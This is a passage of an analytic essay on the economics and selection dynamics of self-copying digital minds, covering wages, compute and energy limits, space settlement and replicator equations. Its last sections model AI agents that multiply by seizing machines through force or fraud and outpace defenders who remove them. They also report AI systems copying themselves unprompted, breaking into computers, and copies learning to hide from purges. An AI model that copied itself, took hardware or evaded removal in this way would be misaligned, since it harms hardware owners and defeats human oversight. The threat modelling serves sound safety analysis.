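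A small amount of demand for work that only humans can do could be enough for human wages to recover. In one variation of his growth model, Hanson supposes that such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 in production, compared with 0.25 for all human labour beforehand. Human wages would initially drop to a fifth of their old level, then rise with output per human, at about 34 per cent a year given his other assumptions, and recover in less than six years. This requires that people keep spending the same fraction of a rapidly growing income on human service, and that either no copy can pass for human or buyers care enough to check.

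### Who receives the surplus

Falling wages make production cheaper, which benefits the owners of land, buildings and other fixed inputs. In the original example, with the wage varying as L^(-1/3), output is initially $75 for each hour of human work, of which $50 goes to wages and $25 to the owners of fixed inputs. When free entry ends, output is 625 times as large, at $46,875. Running the workforce costs $31,250, and the owners of fixed inputs receive the other $15,625. By then, hardware makers earn only a normal return, because competition has removed the high rents they could charge while machines were scarce.

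If the original humans own the fixed inputs and the copies count as equipment, average income has risen from $75 to about $15,600 for each hour that a human used to work, and the $2 wage hardly matters. If the copies count as people, the economy has 15,625 workers who produce an average of $3 an hour each and need $2 of that to stay alive. With the same production and the same wage, average income rises about 200-fold or falls 25-fold, depending on whether the average includes the copies.

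Human owners still have their $15,625 when the copies are counted as people, but they lose some of it if the copies acquire a claim on the surplus. *Superintelligence 17* summarises how Bostrom thought this might happen in a multipolar scenario, his term for a world without a singleton. He assumes cheap substitutes for humans, little regulation and secure property rights. Wages fall as they do under free entry, and capital earns all the income. If every new mind gets a share of a common pool, the population probably outgrows its resources, as *Limits and Downsides* warned. Requiring parents to support their offspring with their own funds avoids this.

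Suppose, in the same example, that every mind is entitled to an equal share of output. At 15,625 workers the share is $3, which is $1 more than a copy costs to run, so anyone can still copy themselves at other people's expense. Copying continues until the share falls to $2, the cost of running a copy, by which point the labour supply has grown 52,734-fold.

| For each original hour of human work | Before copying | Creators pay for their own copies | Every mind gets an equal share |
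|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of labour | 1 | 15,625 | 52,734 |
| Value of one more hour's work | $50 | $2 | $1.33 |
| Total output | $75 | $46,875 | $105,469 |
| Cost of running the workforce | none | $31,250 | $105,469 |
| Left over | $75 | $15,625 | $0 |

Output is highest in the last column, but the copies use all of it to stay in existence. A rule for sharing income has produced the Malthusian result from the previous section, without anyone having to work for less than $2. In the middle column, wages are at subsistence for a copy, but much income is left over, and anyone who spent it on more copies would lose money.

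The common-pool problem complicates the usual proposals for sharing the gains. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing its returns. *Superintelligence 17* reproduces a proposal for governments to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18. These seem sensible for humans, who cannot multiply quickly in response, but if newly made copies also qualified, the payments would give people a financial reason to make more. Giving each original person a fixed sum, to be divided among any copies, avoids this problem, but a copy would then get less than a human child merely because of how it came into being.

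Without some such scheme, humans who own nothing get none of the surplus. Bostrom expects charity or redistribution to support some of them with a small fraction of other people's wealth. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, and warn that the shareholders of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power. People with some capital could also be poor if the population grows to the limit of its resources. In a passage from *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next instalment, Bostrom writes that most humans might then be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings".

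Treating copies as property would keep them from claiming the surplus, but whether that is acceptable depends on what they are. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some digital minds could have "superhumanly strong claims" to resources and influence, partly because mass-produced minds could collectively derive large benefits from them. If that is true of these copies, then in the middle column of the table most of the people in the economy receive only their running costs, and the average income of humans is a poor measure of how well things have gone.

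Hanson thought it might be "especially unwise" to treat uploads as property or tax them especially heavily, because slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled more often than groups who live and trade among everyone else. He preferred moderate taxes on copying to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who lose from copying. But he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would be a tax on the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

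## How long resources can grow faster than reproducers

Abundance lasts while usable resources grow faster than the population that uses them. If resources grow at a rate *g* and the population at a rate *n*, resources per member grow at *g* − *n*, much as in the escape condition for human populations. Suppose Drexler's thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, arrives all at once. If the population then doubles every year and resources double every two years, resources per member halve every two years, and the gain is gone after 20 years. If the population instead doubles every month, the gain lasts about ten months.

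Since copies need no childhood, hardware limits how fast digital minds can multiply, and whoever controls the machines decides whether they multiply that fast. If the owners always run as many copies as they can, resources per copy never rise, however quickly the hardware grows.

### Chips, memory and electricity in 2026

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times the total a year earlier. This total cannot keep growing faster than sales for long, so its growth should also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

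An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, perform about 2 × 10²², or twenty times the total in Restrepo's paper. By his range of estimates for the human brain, that is enough to run between 20,000 and 2 million digital minds that each need as much computation as a brain. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it could support eight billion such minds in 9 to 14 years. Copies of today's AI models probably need much less hardware each.

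Capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI reports that agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Memory matters because each running agent needs its own working record of the task in fast memory, even when many agents share one copy of the model.

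Memory also seems to be the tightest limit at present. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* reports that the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* attributes the current problem to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. Manufacturers are converting production lines from ordinary memory, and a Samsung executive expects the fast kind to make up nearly 30 per cent of output in 2027, up from 20 per cent the year before. They can't convert lines indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants is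 due to open. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that shortages will be worst for agents that work with long records.

Electricity could become the tightest limit if memory production catches up. World electricity generation grows by only a few per cent a year, but the capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* reports that applications to connect to Britain's grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in under a year, mostly because of data centres. These applications show how much developers would like to build, or at least how many places in the queue they want to hold, but they are a poor guide to what developers will build.

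AI has so far been getting a larger share of resources that are themselves growing slowly, so the present pace cannot last unless the rest of the economy speeds up. All the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about one two-thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that humans use. If the chips' power use tripled every year, as OpenAI's capacity has, it would equal all present human energy use in seven years. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly 1 per cent of world output, and calculates that the leading companies could eventually sustain fourfold growth in computing power only if investment more than doubled every year. Even if it only doubled each year, investment would take up the whole world's output within seven years.

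### How fast automated industry could expand

Total resources could grow much faster if machines did all the work of making more machines, which some writers call an industrial explosion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such growth could be from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow using only its own products.

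He estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need so much capital. Without burning fossil fuels, each doubling of output would take closer to two years than one.

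These estimates assume no new technology, which probably makes them too low, but they also assume that AI can run every kind of machine. Binder thinks a few tasks that still need humans would not matter much at first. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. A more serious problem is that the method, unlike Hanson's growth model, assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Binder's assumption seems reasonable for the first few doublings, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become far more expensive without slowing growth much, but it is much less reasonable for 20 or 30 doublings.

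In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that reproduce without human help, and finally builds things with atomic precision. Weekly doubling presumably belongs to the last phase. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so physics does not rule out weekly doubling, but no factory comes close. A forecast that depends on an unbuilt technology deserves less confidence than one based on how factories already work.

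The maximum growth rate in von Neumann's method requires reinvesting all output, which leaves nothing for people to consume. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of output, the economy would double every 20 months. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. He expects most owners to reinvest more than half of output to keep up with one another.

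### The physical ceiling

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 1.9 × 10¹³ times human energy use, so energy use could double only 44 times before it matched the Sun's entire output. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, just 13 doublings above present use, and heat would become a problem on Earth well before then. If the energy came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, waste heat after six doublings would be about 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the current warming effect of human greenhouse gases.

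The table shows how long it takes to cover these distances at different growth rates. The last column assumes that each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars is as bright as the Sun and can be reached instantly.

| Growth rate | To all sunlight reaching Earth | To the Sun's whole output | To every star in the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every week | 13 weeks | 44 weeks | 82 weeks |
| Doubling every 9 months | 10 years | 33 years | 61 years |
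| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years | 82 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 26 years | 88 years | 164 years |
| 5% a year | 190 years | 630 years | 1,160 years |
| 3% a year | 310 years | 1,030 years | 1,920 years |
| 1% a year | 910 years | 3,070 years | 5,710 years |

The same figures apply to a population using up the available energy. If industry doubles every year while the population grows by 1 per cent, energy use reaches the Sun's full output in 44 years, but energy per head does not fall back to today's level for about 3,070 years. If the population grows by 5 per cent a year, the rate of Drexler's fast-growing minority, energy per head falls back to today's level after about 630 years. If the population doubles every year along with industry, energy per head never rises. The top row shows the limits of the forecasts as well as the ceiling on energy. Moving material between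 planets takes months, so weekly doubling would have to slow down long before industry used all the Sun's energy.

Digital minds need computation rather than energy itself, and better computers could get much more computation from each watt. Restrepo's figure for the possible long-run total, 10⁵⁴ operations a second, is about 105 doublings above today's 2 × 10²². At one doubling every nine months, those doublings would take 79 years. A ceiling a million times higher would add only 20 doublings, or another 15 years, so the exact ceiling makes little difference for a population growing this fast.

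### Why settling space does not remove the limit

A civilisation that has used up one star can go to others, and getting started may take little of a star's energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes 30-gram machines that could copy themselves on arrival in another galaxy. With the fuel needed to slow down, each probe would weigh 35 tonnes at launch to travel at half the speed of light, 15 tonnes at 80 per cent, or 5 kilograms at 99 per cent if it carried antimatter. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start settling the entire reachable universe.

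The trouble is the speed of light. If settlers spread outwards in all directions at a constant speed *v*, then after *t* years they occupy a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)πv³t³

A sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed v has a volume of V = (4/3)πv³t³ after t years. The volume grows by 4πv³t² a year, which is a proportional growth rate of 3/t. That is 3 per cent a year after 100 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Within a flat galaxy, the rate drops to 2/t once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick.

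The speed cancels out, so faster ships do not change the growth rate. They make the sphere larger at any given time, but travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light instead of 50 per cent multiplies its volume by only about eight, or three doublings.

If a population grows at a steady rate *n*, resources per member peak after 3/n years. For a population that doubles every year, the peak comes after a little over four years, about when the fastest possible ship would reach the nearest star. If a population growing by 1 per cent a year is using everything in the sphere ten years after expansion begins, resources per member rise almost 1,500-fold by year 300, then fall back to their year-10 level by about year 1,520.

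Even this cubic growth ends, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 5 billion parsecs (16 billion light-years) permanently out of reach (Sandberg 2018, *Space races*).

Competition could also use up resources before the population fills the space available. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while and launch ships, which he calls seeds, towards new oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, *T* the time between their foundings, and *G* the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. After long enough, the colonists at the very front are those whose strategy gives

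the largest x/T for which G ≥ 1

If colonists at the front had two surviving seeds each, some of their descendants could pull ahead by giving up part of that growth to leave sooner or travel further. This continues until *G* is 1, when a colony at the front may launch a million seeds but on average only one survives. Its lineage then only just maintains itself, which is the Malthusian condition, even though the region is full of unclaimed resources. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front instead of building anything durable.

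Hanson's result requires many generations of colonists, each with a chance to vary. Sandberg points out that settlers who send probes directly to distant galaxies go through few generations, which gives selection fewer chances to act. He also assumes that settlers can hold what they claim, because they could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. But he concedes that his earlier model with Armstrong was not designed for speed, and that internal competition might lead settlers to choose differently. Hanson's result therefore looks avoidable if the original settlers can launch nearly all the probes themselves, though the 3/t limit applies either way.

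### Is there time to set lasting rules?

One could still argue that 44 years, let alone 1,000, is long enough to agree on lasting rules about reproduction and settlement. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that humans all still live on or just above one planet but will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they might want to settle some things for all their descendants before then.

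Several facts favour this reply. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so parties anywhere among the planets could still negotiate. They may also have little reason to leave early, since in the cases Hanson could solve, colonists do best by staying until growth at home slows. If a civilisation has no rivals, a thousand-year delay would reduce the volume it could eventually reach by only about one part in five million. Governments can also act quickly when nobody has much to lose yet. The Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to claim territory in space, opened for signature in 1967, ten years after the first satellite.

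Groups lose much more by waiting when they have rivals. Sandberg finds that if two groups race for the universe and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything. Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, so terms that suited both sides when negotiations began might not suit the leader by the end. He also doubts that governments could stop the build-out, since any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than those that did not. Rules that permit growth but restrict copying might be easier to accept, though a country that broke them would gain workers.

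There is probably enough time to agree on who may settle other stars, at least if industry doubles yearly rather than weekly. Agreeing on a limit to copying is more urgent, because owners could fill their machines with copies in the first year and keep them full for the next 43 years, even as total wealth grew enormously. A limit adopted near the ceiling would come after most of the copying had happened, and if the copies are people, nobody could just switch them off to restore the earlier abundance.

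## How selection works among kinds that copy at different rates

Selection can change a population's makeup long before anything runs short. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though it takes nothing from the other. Lewontin notes that Darwin arrived at natural selection through Malthus, but that the argument does not require competition for a scarce resource. An industry that doubled every year would take 44 years to reach the Sun's whole output, and selection could act throughout that time.

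Lewontin says that a population will evolve as long as three conditions hold. Individuals must differ (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). He doesn't specify how inheritance must work, so a copied file can meet the third condition as well as a gene can. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, finds all three conditions among AI agents. Agents differ in their algorithms and data, those that are cheaper, more accurate or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace others, and developers adapt new versions from old ones.

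The conditions for selection are easy to meet, so we can predict little from them alone. Crop breeding also meets them, and people don't generally see it as a threat. The outcome depends on how much faster some kinds copy than others and on where new kinds come from.

### How fast the shares change

Suppose that a population contains several kinds, and that kind *i* has N_i members and grows at a rate f_i per member, so that dN_i/dt = f_i N_i. Let x_i be its share of the population. Dividing N_i by the total and differentiating gives the replicator equation:

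dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

where f̄ = Σ x_j f_j is the average growth rate, with each kind weighted by its share. A kind gains share if it grows faster than this average. If it grows more slowly, it loses share, even while its numbers rise.

For two kinds with constant rates, dividing each equation by x_i shows that the first kind's share grows at the rate f₁ − f̄ and the second's at f₂ − f̄. Subtracting one from the other removes f̄, so the logarithm of x₁/x₂ changes at the constant rate f₁ − f₂. Therefore

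x₁(t)/x₂(t) = [x₁(0)/x₂(0)] × e^((f₁−f₂)t)

Selection depends only on the gap between the copying rates. The table shows how many times the slower kind doubles before the faster one makes up half the population.

| Growth rate of the faster kind | Doublings if it starts at 1% | Doublings if it starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 663 | 1,993 |
| 10% higher | 66 | 199 |
| 50% higher | 13 | 40 |
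| Twice as high | 7 | 20 |

Small differences in growth rate take a long time to change a population's makeup. After 44 doublings, a kind that began at 1 per cent and grew 10 per cent faster than everyone else would still make up less than a fifth of the population. One that grew twice as fast would have taken over long before then. Selection continues after the population reaches its ceiling. The average growth rate falls to zero, but kinds that replace their lost members faster than others keep gaining share, and the time they have to do so is no longer limited.

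George Price, an American population geneticist, found a more general equation, which tracks the average amount of a trait instead of the shares of different kinds. Let *z* be how much of the trait an individual has, *w* the number of descendants it leaves in the next generation, and Δz the difference between those descendants' average and its own amount. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where bars denote averages, Cov is the covariance and E the average over all parents. The first term is selection: the average rises if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is whatever happens between parent and offspring, counting parents with many offspring more heavily.

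For example, suppose half of a group of digital workers take two hours off a day and leave one copy each, while the other half take no time off and leave three each. Average time off falls from one hour to half an hour. Since the copies are exact, the second term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. If the owners retrain every copy to take half an hour more off than its original did, the second term adds half an hour and the average stays at one hour. But to keep it there, the owners have to continue retraining the copies for as long as time off reduces copying.

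The equation that Collins and Page applied to human fertility is a special case. When heritability is 0.3, the second term cancels 70 per cent of the change that selection would otherwise produce, because children only partly resemble their parents.

### Experiments with fast copiers

In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois took RNA from a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a tube with free nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, and the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA. They then moved some of the RNA to a fresh tube, repeating this for 74 transfers. The virus normally needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the enzyme, but the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the RNA didn't have to infect anything. Strands that lost those genes could still be copied, and in less time. The RNA lost more than four-fifths of its length. The most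 famous of these shortened strands, Spiegelman's Monster, has 218 nucleotides, about a twentieth of the virus's roughly 4,200.

Strands could also change in traits other than speed. Lewontin describes a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor of copying. With the inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. By the formula above, the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands would rise about 42,000-fold in an hour if supplies lasted. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so their ratio stayed the same.

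The ecologist Thomas Ray saw something similar in software. In Tierra, his simulation from the early 1990s, programs copy themselves with random changes and compete for memory and processor time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Some of its descendants had only 45, having lost the code for copying, and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites copied faster because they were shorter, but they could not displace their hosts entirely because they needed them to reproduce. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes that such systems have also produced parasites of the parasites and evolutionary arms races.

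An experiment in Avida, a later platform of the same general type, shows that a slower copier can beat a faster one. Claus Wilke and colleagues took 40 ancestral programs and let each evolve twice, once at one mutation rate and once at four times that rate. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier won in every pair once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less harm to its offspring. For example, if the faster kind makes three copies for every two that the slower kind makes, but 60 per cent of its copies fail and only 20 per cent of the slower kind's do, it ends up with 1.2 working copies to the slower kind's 1.6.

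### When the fastest copier does not take over

Tierra's parasites were subject to frequency-dependent selection, in which a kind's growth rate depends on how common it is. Suppose parasites copy at a rate of 3h, where *h* is the hosts' share of the population, while hosts always copy at a rate of 1. The parasites' share grows when hosts make up more than a third of the population and shrinks when hosts make up less, so the mixture settles at one-third hosts. The replicator equation still applies, but the exponential formula does not, because the parasites' copying rate is no longer constant.

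Lewontin says that in simple cases without this kind of dependence, no stable mixture is possible and one type disappears. In his example from evening primroses, pollen carrying one version of a gene has a 2.7-to-1 advantage over pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes this advantage, the weaker version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

Separate niches also allow several kinds to coexist. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that when exponentially growing types depend on a single shared resource, the fastest-growing type excludes the rest. More resources allow more types to coexist. According to *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, the four nucleotides can support at most four kinds of paired RNA strand if nothing else regulates their numbers.

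Digital minds would all need hardware, but different kinds could serve different customers. Once there are so many digital lawyers that another would not earn its rent, digital engineers can still multiply. These niches preserve variety but do little to preserve slack, because the fastest copier among equally good lawyers can still displace the rest.

Another exception depends on how growth varies with numbers. Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, both theoretical biologists, described early replicators with a growth law that *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* gives as

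dx/dt = kx^q

where *x* is now a concentration instead of a share, *k* measures how good the type is at copying, and *q* determines the shape of growth. If q = 1, growth is exponential and the better copier wins. If q = 1/2, the square root of *x* rises by k/2 in every unit of time, so after long enough the ratio between two types settles at (k₁/k₂)². A type that copies twice as well ends up four times as common, and the other type survives. Biologists call this parabolic growth. It occurs in short strands of RNA because they stick together in pairs, and a paired strand cannot be copied until it comes loose.

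If *q* is above 1, each member reproduces faster as its kind becomes more common, so a kind with a head start can outcompete one that copies better. With *q* = 2, a newcomer that copies twice as well but has only 1 per cent of the incumbent's numbers grows at a fiftieth of the incumbent's rate. *Hypercycle*, which deals with rings of molecules that help one another to copy, calls this "one-for-ever selection". Digital minds might behave this way if larger lineages got cheaper hardware or learned more from having more members working. That would make a distributed outcome less likely, since whichever lineage grew large first would tend to keep its lead.

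In the parabolic case, where q is below 1, the simple equation makes growth per member infinite as a type becomes rare, so nothing can die out. Kovács and colleagues show that this flaw is part of the reason some theorists have concluded that every type could survive. The Kovács model represents the pairing of strands explicitly. In it, a rare type has a finite maximum growth rate and disappears if the rest of the population turns over faster than that.

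They also simulated ten types, only one of which grew exponentially, with a maximum rate of 2.00. It shut out the four types with lower maximum rates. The five with higher rates could persist alongside it, but it absorbed every further increase in the total population, so they could become rare enough to die out by chance. More raw material for a fixed total population generally left fewer types alive, so abundance does not necessarily relax selection. Since a file does not become harder to copy as it becomes more common, digital minds would probably grow exponentially except where their markets filled up.

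Competition between groups can restrain fast copiers within them. Lewontin reports that in the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle copies faster than the normal one inside the cell, but fungi with only the abnormal particle die, so both particles persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an "interactor" as whatever interacts with the environment as a whole and so determines which replicators spread. For digital minds, a model's file could be the replicator and the firm that runs it could be the interactor. But a firm's collapse would restrain its fast copiers only if they were lost with it, and software is easy to move. Groups can also restart selection where it had stalled. *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry* explains that parabolic replicators rarely outcompete one another when mixed, but that putting them in compartments lets whole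 compartments compete.

In an unpredictable environment, the kind that leaves the most copies on average can still lose. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which every generation faces one of two conditions, and anyone who prepared for the wrong one leaves no offspring. Suppose the first condition occurs 60 per cent of the time and a correct choice produces three offspring. A lineage whose members all prepare for the first condition averages 1.8 offspring each, the highest possible figure, but dies out the first time the second condition occurs. The best long-run strategy is to split 60 to 40, matching the odds. That lineage averages only 1.56 offspring each but grows by about 53 per cent a generation over the long run. A lineage of digital minds that spent everything on copies suited to today's market would risk dying out in the same way.

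### What exact copying changes

Viruses and Tierra's programs make mistakes when they copy themselves, which creates new kinds. Computers can avoid nearly all of these mistakes. If a machine compares a 256-bit cryptographic checksum of every copy with that of the original and discards any that differ, a randomly corrupted copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. Selection would still operate among existing kinds, but copying would produce no new ones. Change would stop once one kind had displaced the others or the survivors had settled into a stable mixture.

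Selection among existing kinds can raise the population's average growth rate only to that of the fastest kind. If growth rates among the kinds follow a bell curve, the fastest of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the fastest of a million about 4.9. Spiegelman's RNA did not have this limit, because copying errors kept producing strands shorter than any he had started with.

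The limit affects Hanson's expectation that selection would remove minds reluctant to copy themselves. If copying is exact and every kind in the original population is reluctant, population growth could stop permanently. That seems possible if a few developers carefully choose a handful of kinds, but unlikely with millions of different minds, since one willing kind would be enough to keep the population growing. A kind that began as one-millionth of the population and copied twice as fast as the rest would make up about half the population by the time the others had doubled 20 times.

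A perfect copy can also change after it starts running. Developers retrain their models, and anyone else who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can do the same. A mind that learns on the job comes to differ from its original, and if its owners copy it, the new copies inherit what it learned. Deliberate redesign also produces new kinds. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks that humans chose.

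These sources of variation could work much faster than copying errors. Lo and Zhao compare three populations after a change in their environment. If behaviour is fixed at birth, the population adapts only as members who already behave in the best way spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. With inherited learning, such members don't need to exist at the start. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt fastest, provided that they learn well enough. Testing more variants always helps, though on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling. But if the agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, testing more only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

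There can also be too much variation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) lists a bounded rate of variation among its conditions for adaptation. Copies that barely resemble their originals cannot pass on an advantage, so constant random redesign would prevent selection from working almost as surely as perfect copying does.

An owner could block most of these changes by forbidding retraining, erasing what each copy learns and restarting it from a verified original. This holds the second term of the Price equation at zero. But the copies would also lose useful experience, which could make them worse at a job where conditions change. A rival that let its copies learn would have an advantage in such a job, so owners have some reason to allow the variation that selection depends on.

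Control is harder still when the weights are public. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that open weights look "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying and modification are easy and many people influence what spreads. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of separate people produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He may be right that humans would still do the selecting, but thousands of breeders would also create far more kinds than one cautious firm.

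*Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. It accepts that this is not yet a result of evolution. Such a copy adds to the numbers of its kind without creating a new kind. The same authors had also warned that imperfect attempts to stamp out evolving AI would favour whatever was best at evading them, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Copies that could rewrite their own code might learn to hide. If all the copies were identical and could not change, those that survived a purge would owe their survival to luck, and would be no harder to find the next time.

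## Whether one unrestrained replicator can outgrow a self-limiting population

Suppose a billion digital minds have agreed not to copy themselves, so that each has plenty to spare. One agent ignores the agreement and doubles every month. There are 1,024 copies of it after 10 months, about a million after 20, and about 1.07 billion after 30, which is more than everyone else combined. Outnumbering a trillion minds would take only ten months longer. A self-limiting agent, which copies itself less than it could, seems bound to lose to an unrestrained replicator, which turns all the resources it can get into copies.

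The calculation assumes that resources are free, but each copy needs a machine and the power to run it. The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each copy needs one H100, the replicator would need every AI chip in the world after about 27 months, when it had 160 million copies. Other people own those chips, so it would have to buy them, take them, or find resources that nobody has claimed.

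### Buying, taking and claiming

An agent that pays for its resources can grow only from profit. The digital worker in the earlier example costs $2 an hour to run. If hardware owners require a deposit of two years' running costs before they accept a new copy, each new copy needs about $35,000 up front. At a wage of $50 an hour, a copy that works around the clock makes a profit of $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. It can therefore pay for another copy every month, and its lineage doubles monthly. If the wage falls to $3, each copy's profit is $730 a month and doubling takes nearly three years. At $2, the copies make no profit and the lineage cannot grow.

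Once a population has copied itself down to subsistence, wages only cover running costs, so a replicator has no profit to reinvest, but the population has no abundance left to protect. A billion minds that limit their numbers keep wages high, and those wages would finance a replicator's growth. They can remove the profit without copying themselves, for example by taxing each copy's work by the difference between the wage and the running cost. If they own the hardware, they can also refuse to rent it to the replicator, or raise the rent until the replicator has nothing left to reinvest. A replicator that already owns machines could still accumulate more by saving a larger share of its income than other owners do, but that is much slower than doubling every month.

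An agent that takes machines by force or fraud doesn't need a profit. It does need to make copies faster than defenders find and remove them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, write this condition as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where N is the number of agents, τ is how long an attempt to add more takes, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. If defenders remove a fifth of the agents in each round and every success adds one, more than one attempt in five has to succeed.

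Even a lineage that meets this condition can die out early by bad luck. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a lineage that starts with one member and reproduces 20 per cent faster than it loses members has an 83 per cent chance of extinction. If it starts with ten members, the chance is 16 per cent.

Numbers make no difference to the condition if agents work independently, because N multiplies gains and losses alike. Agents that share what they discover could become more successful as their numbers grow. Crawley and Tanaka model this as

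p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents and β measures how much collaboration helps. This produces a threshold population, below which the agents die out and above which they multiply:

N* = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time, when they would need 20 per cent to grow. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4 per cent. A group of more than about 463 would still grow, although its agents are individually no more capable than the 16 in the test. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who studied how animals such as goldfish benefit from living in groups.

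The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling β lowers it to 86 agents, and halving β raises it to about 13,000. If defenders remove copies twice as fast, agents need a 40 per cent success rate and the threshold rises to about 1.7 million. Modest improvements in removal could therefore prevent a small group from growing. The model also assumes that stealable machines never run short and that defenders remove a constant fraction of agents however many there are, although a large population might be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that present systems are near the threshold, but they note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

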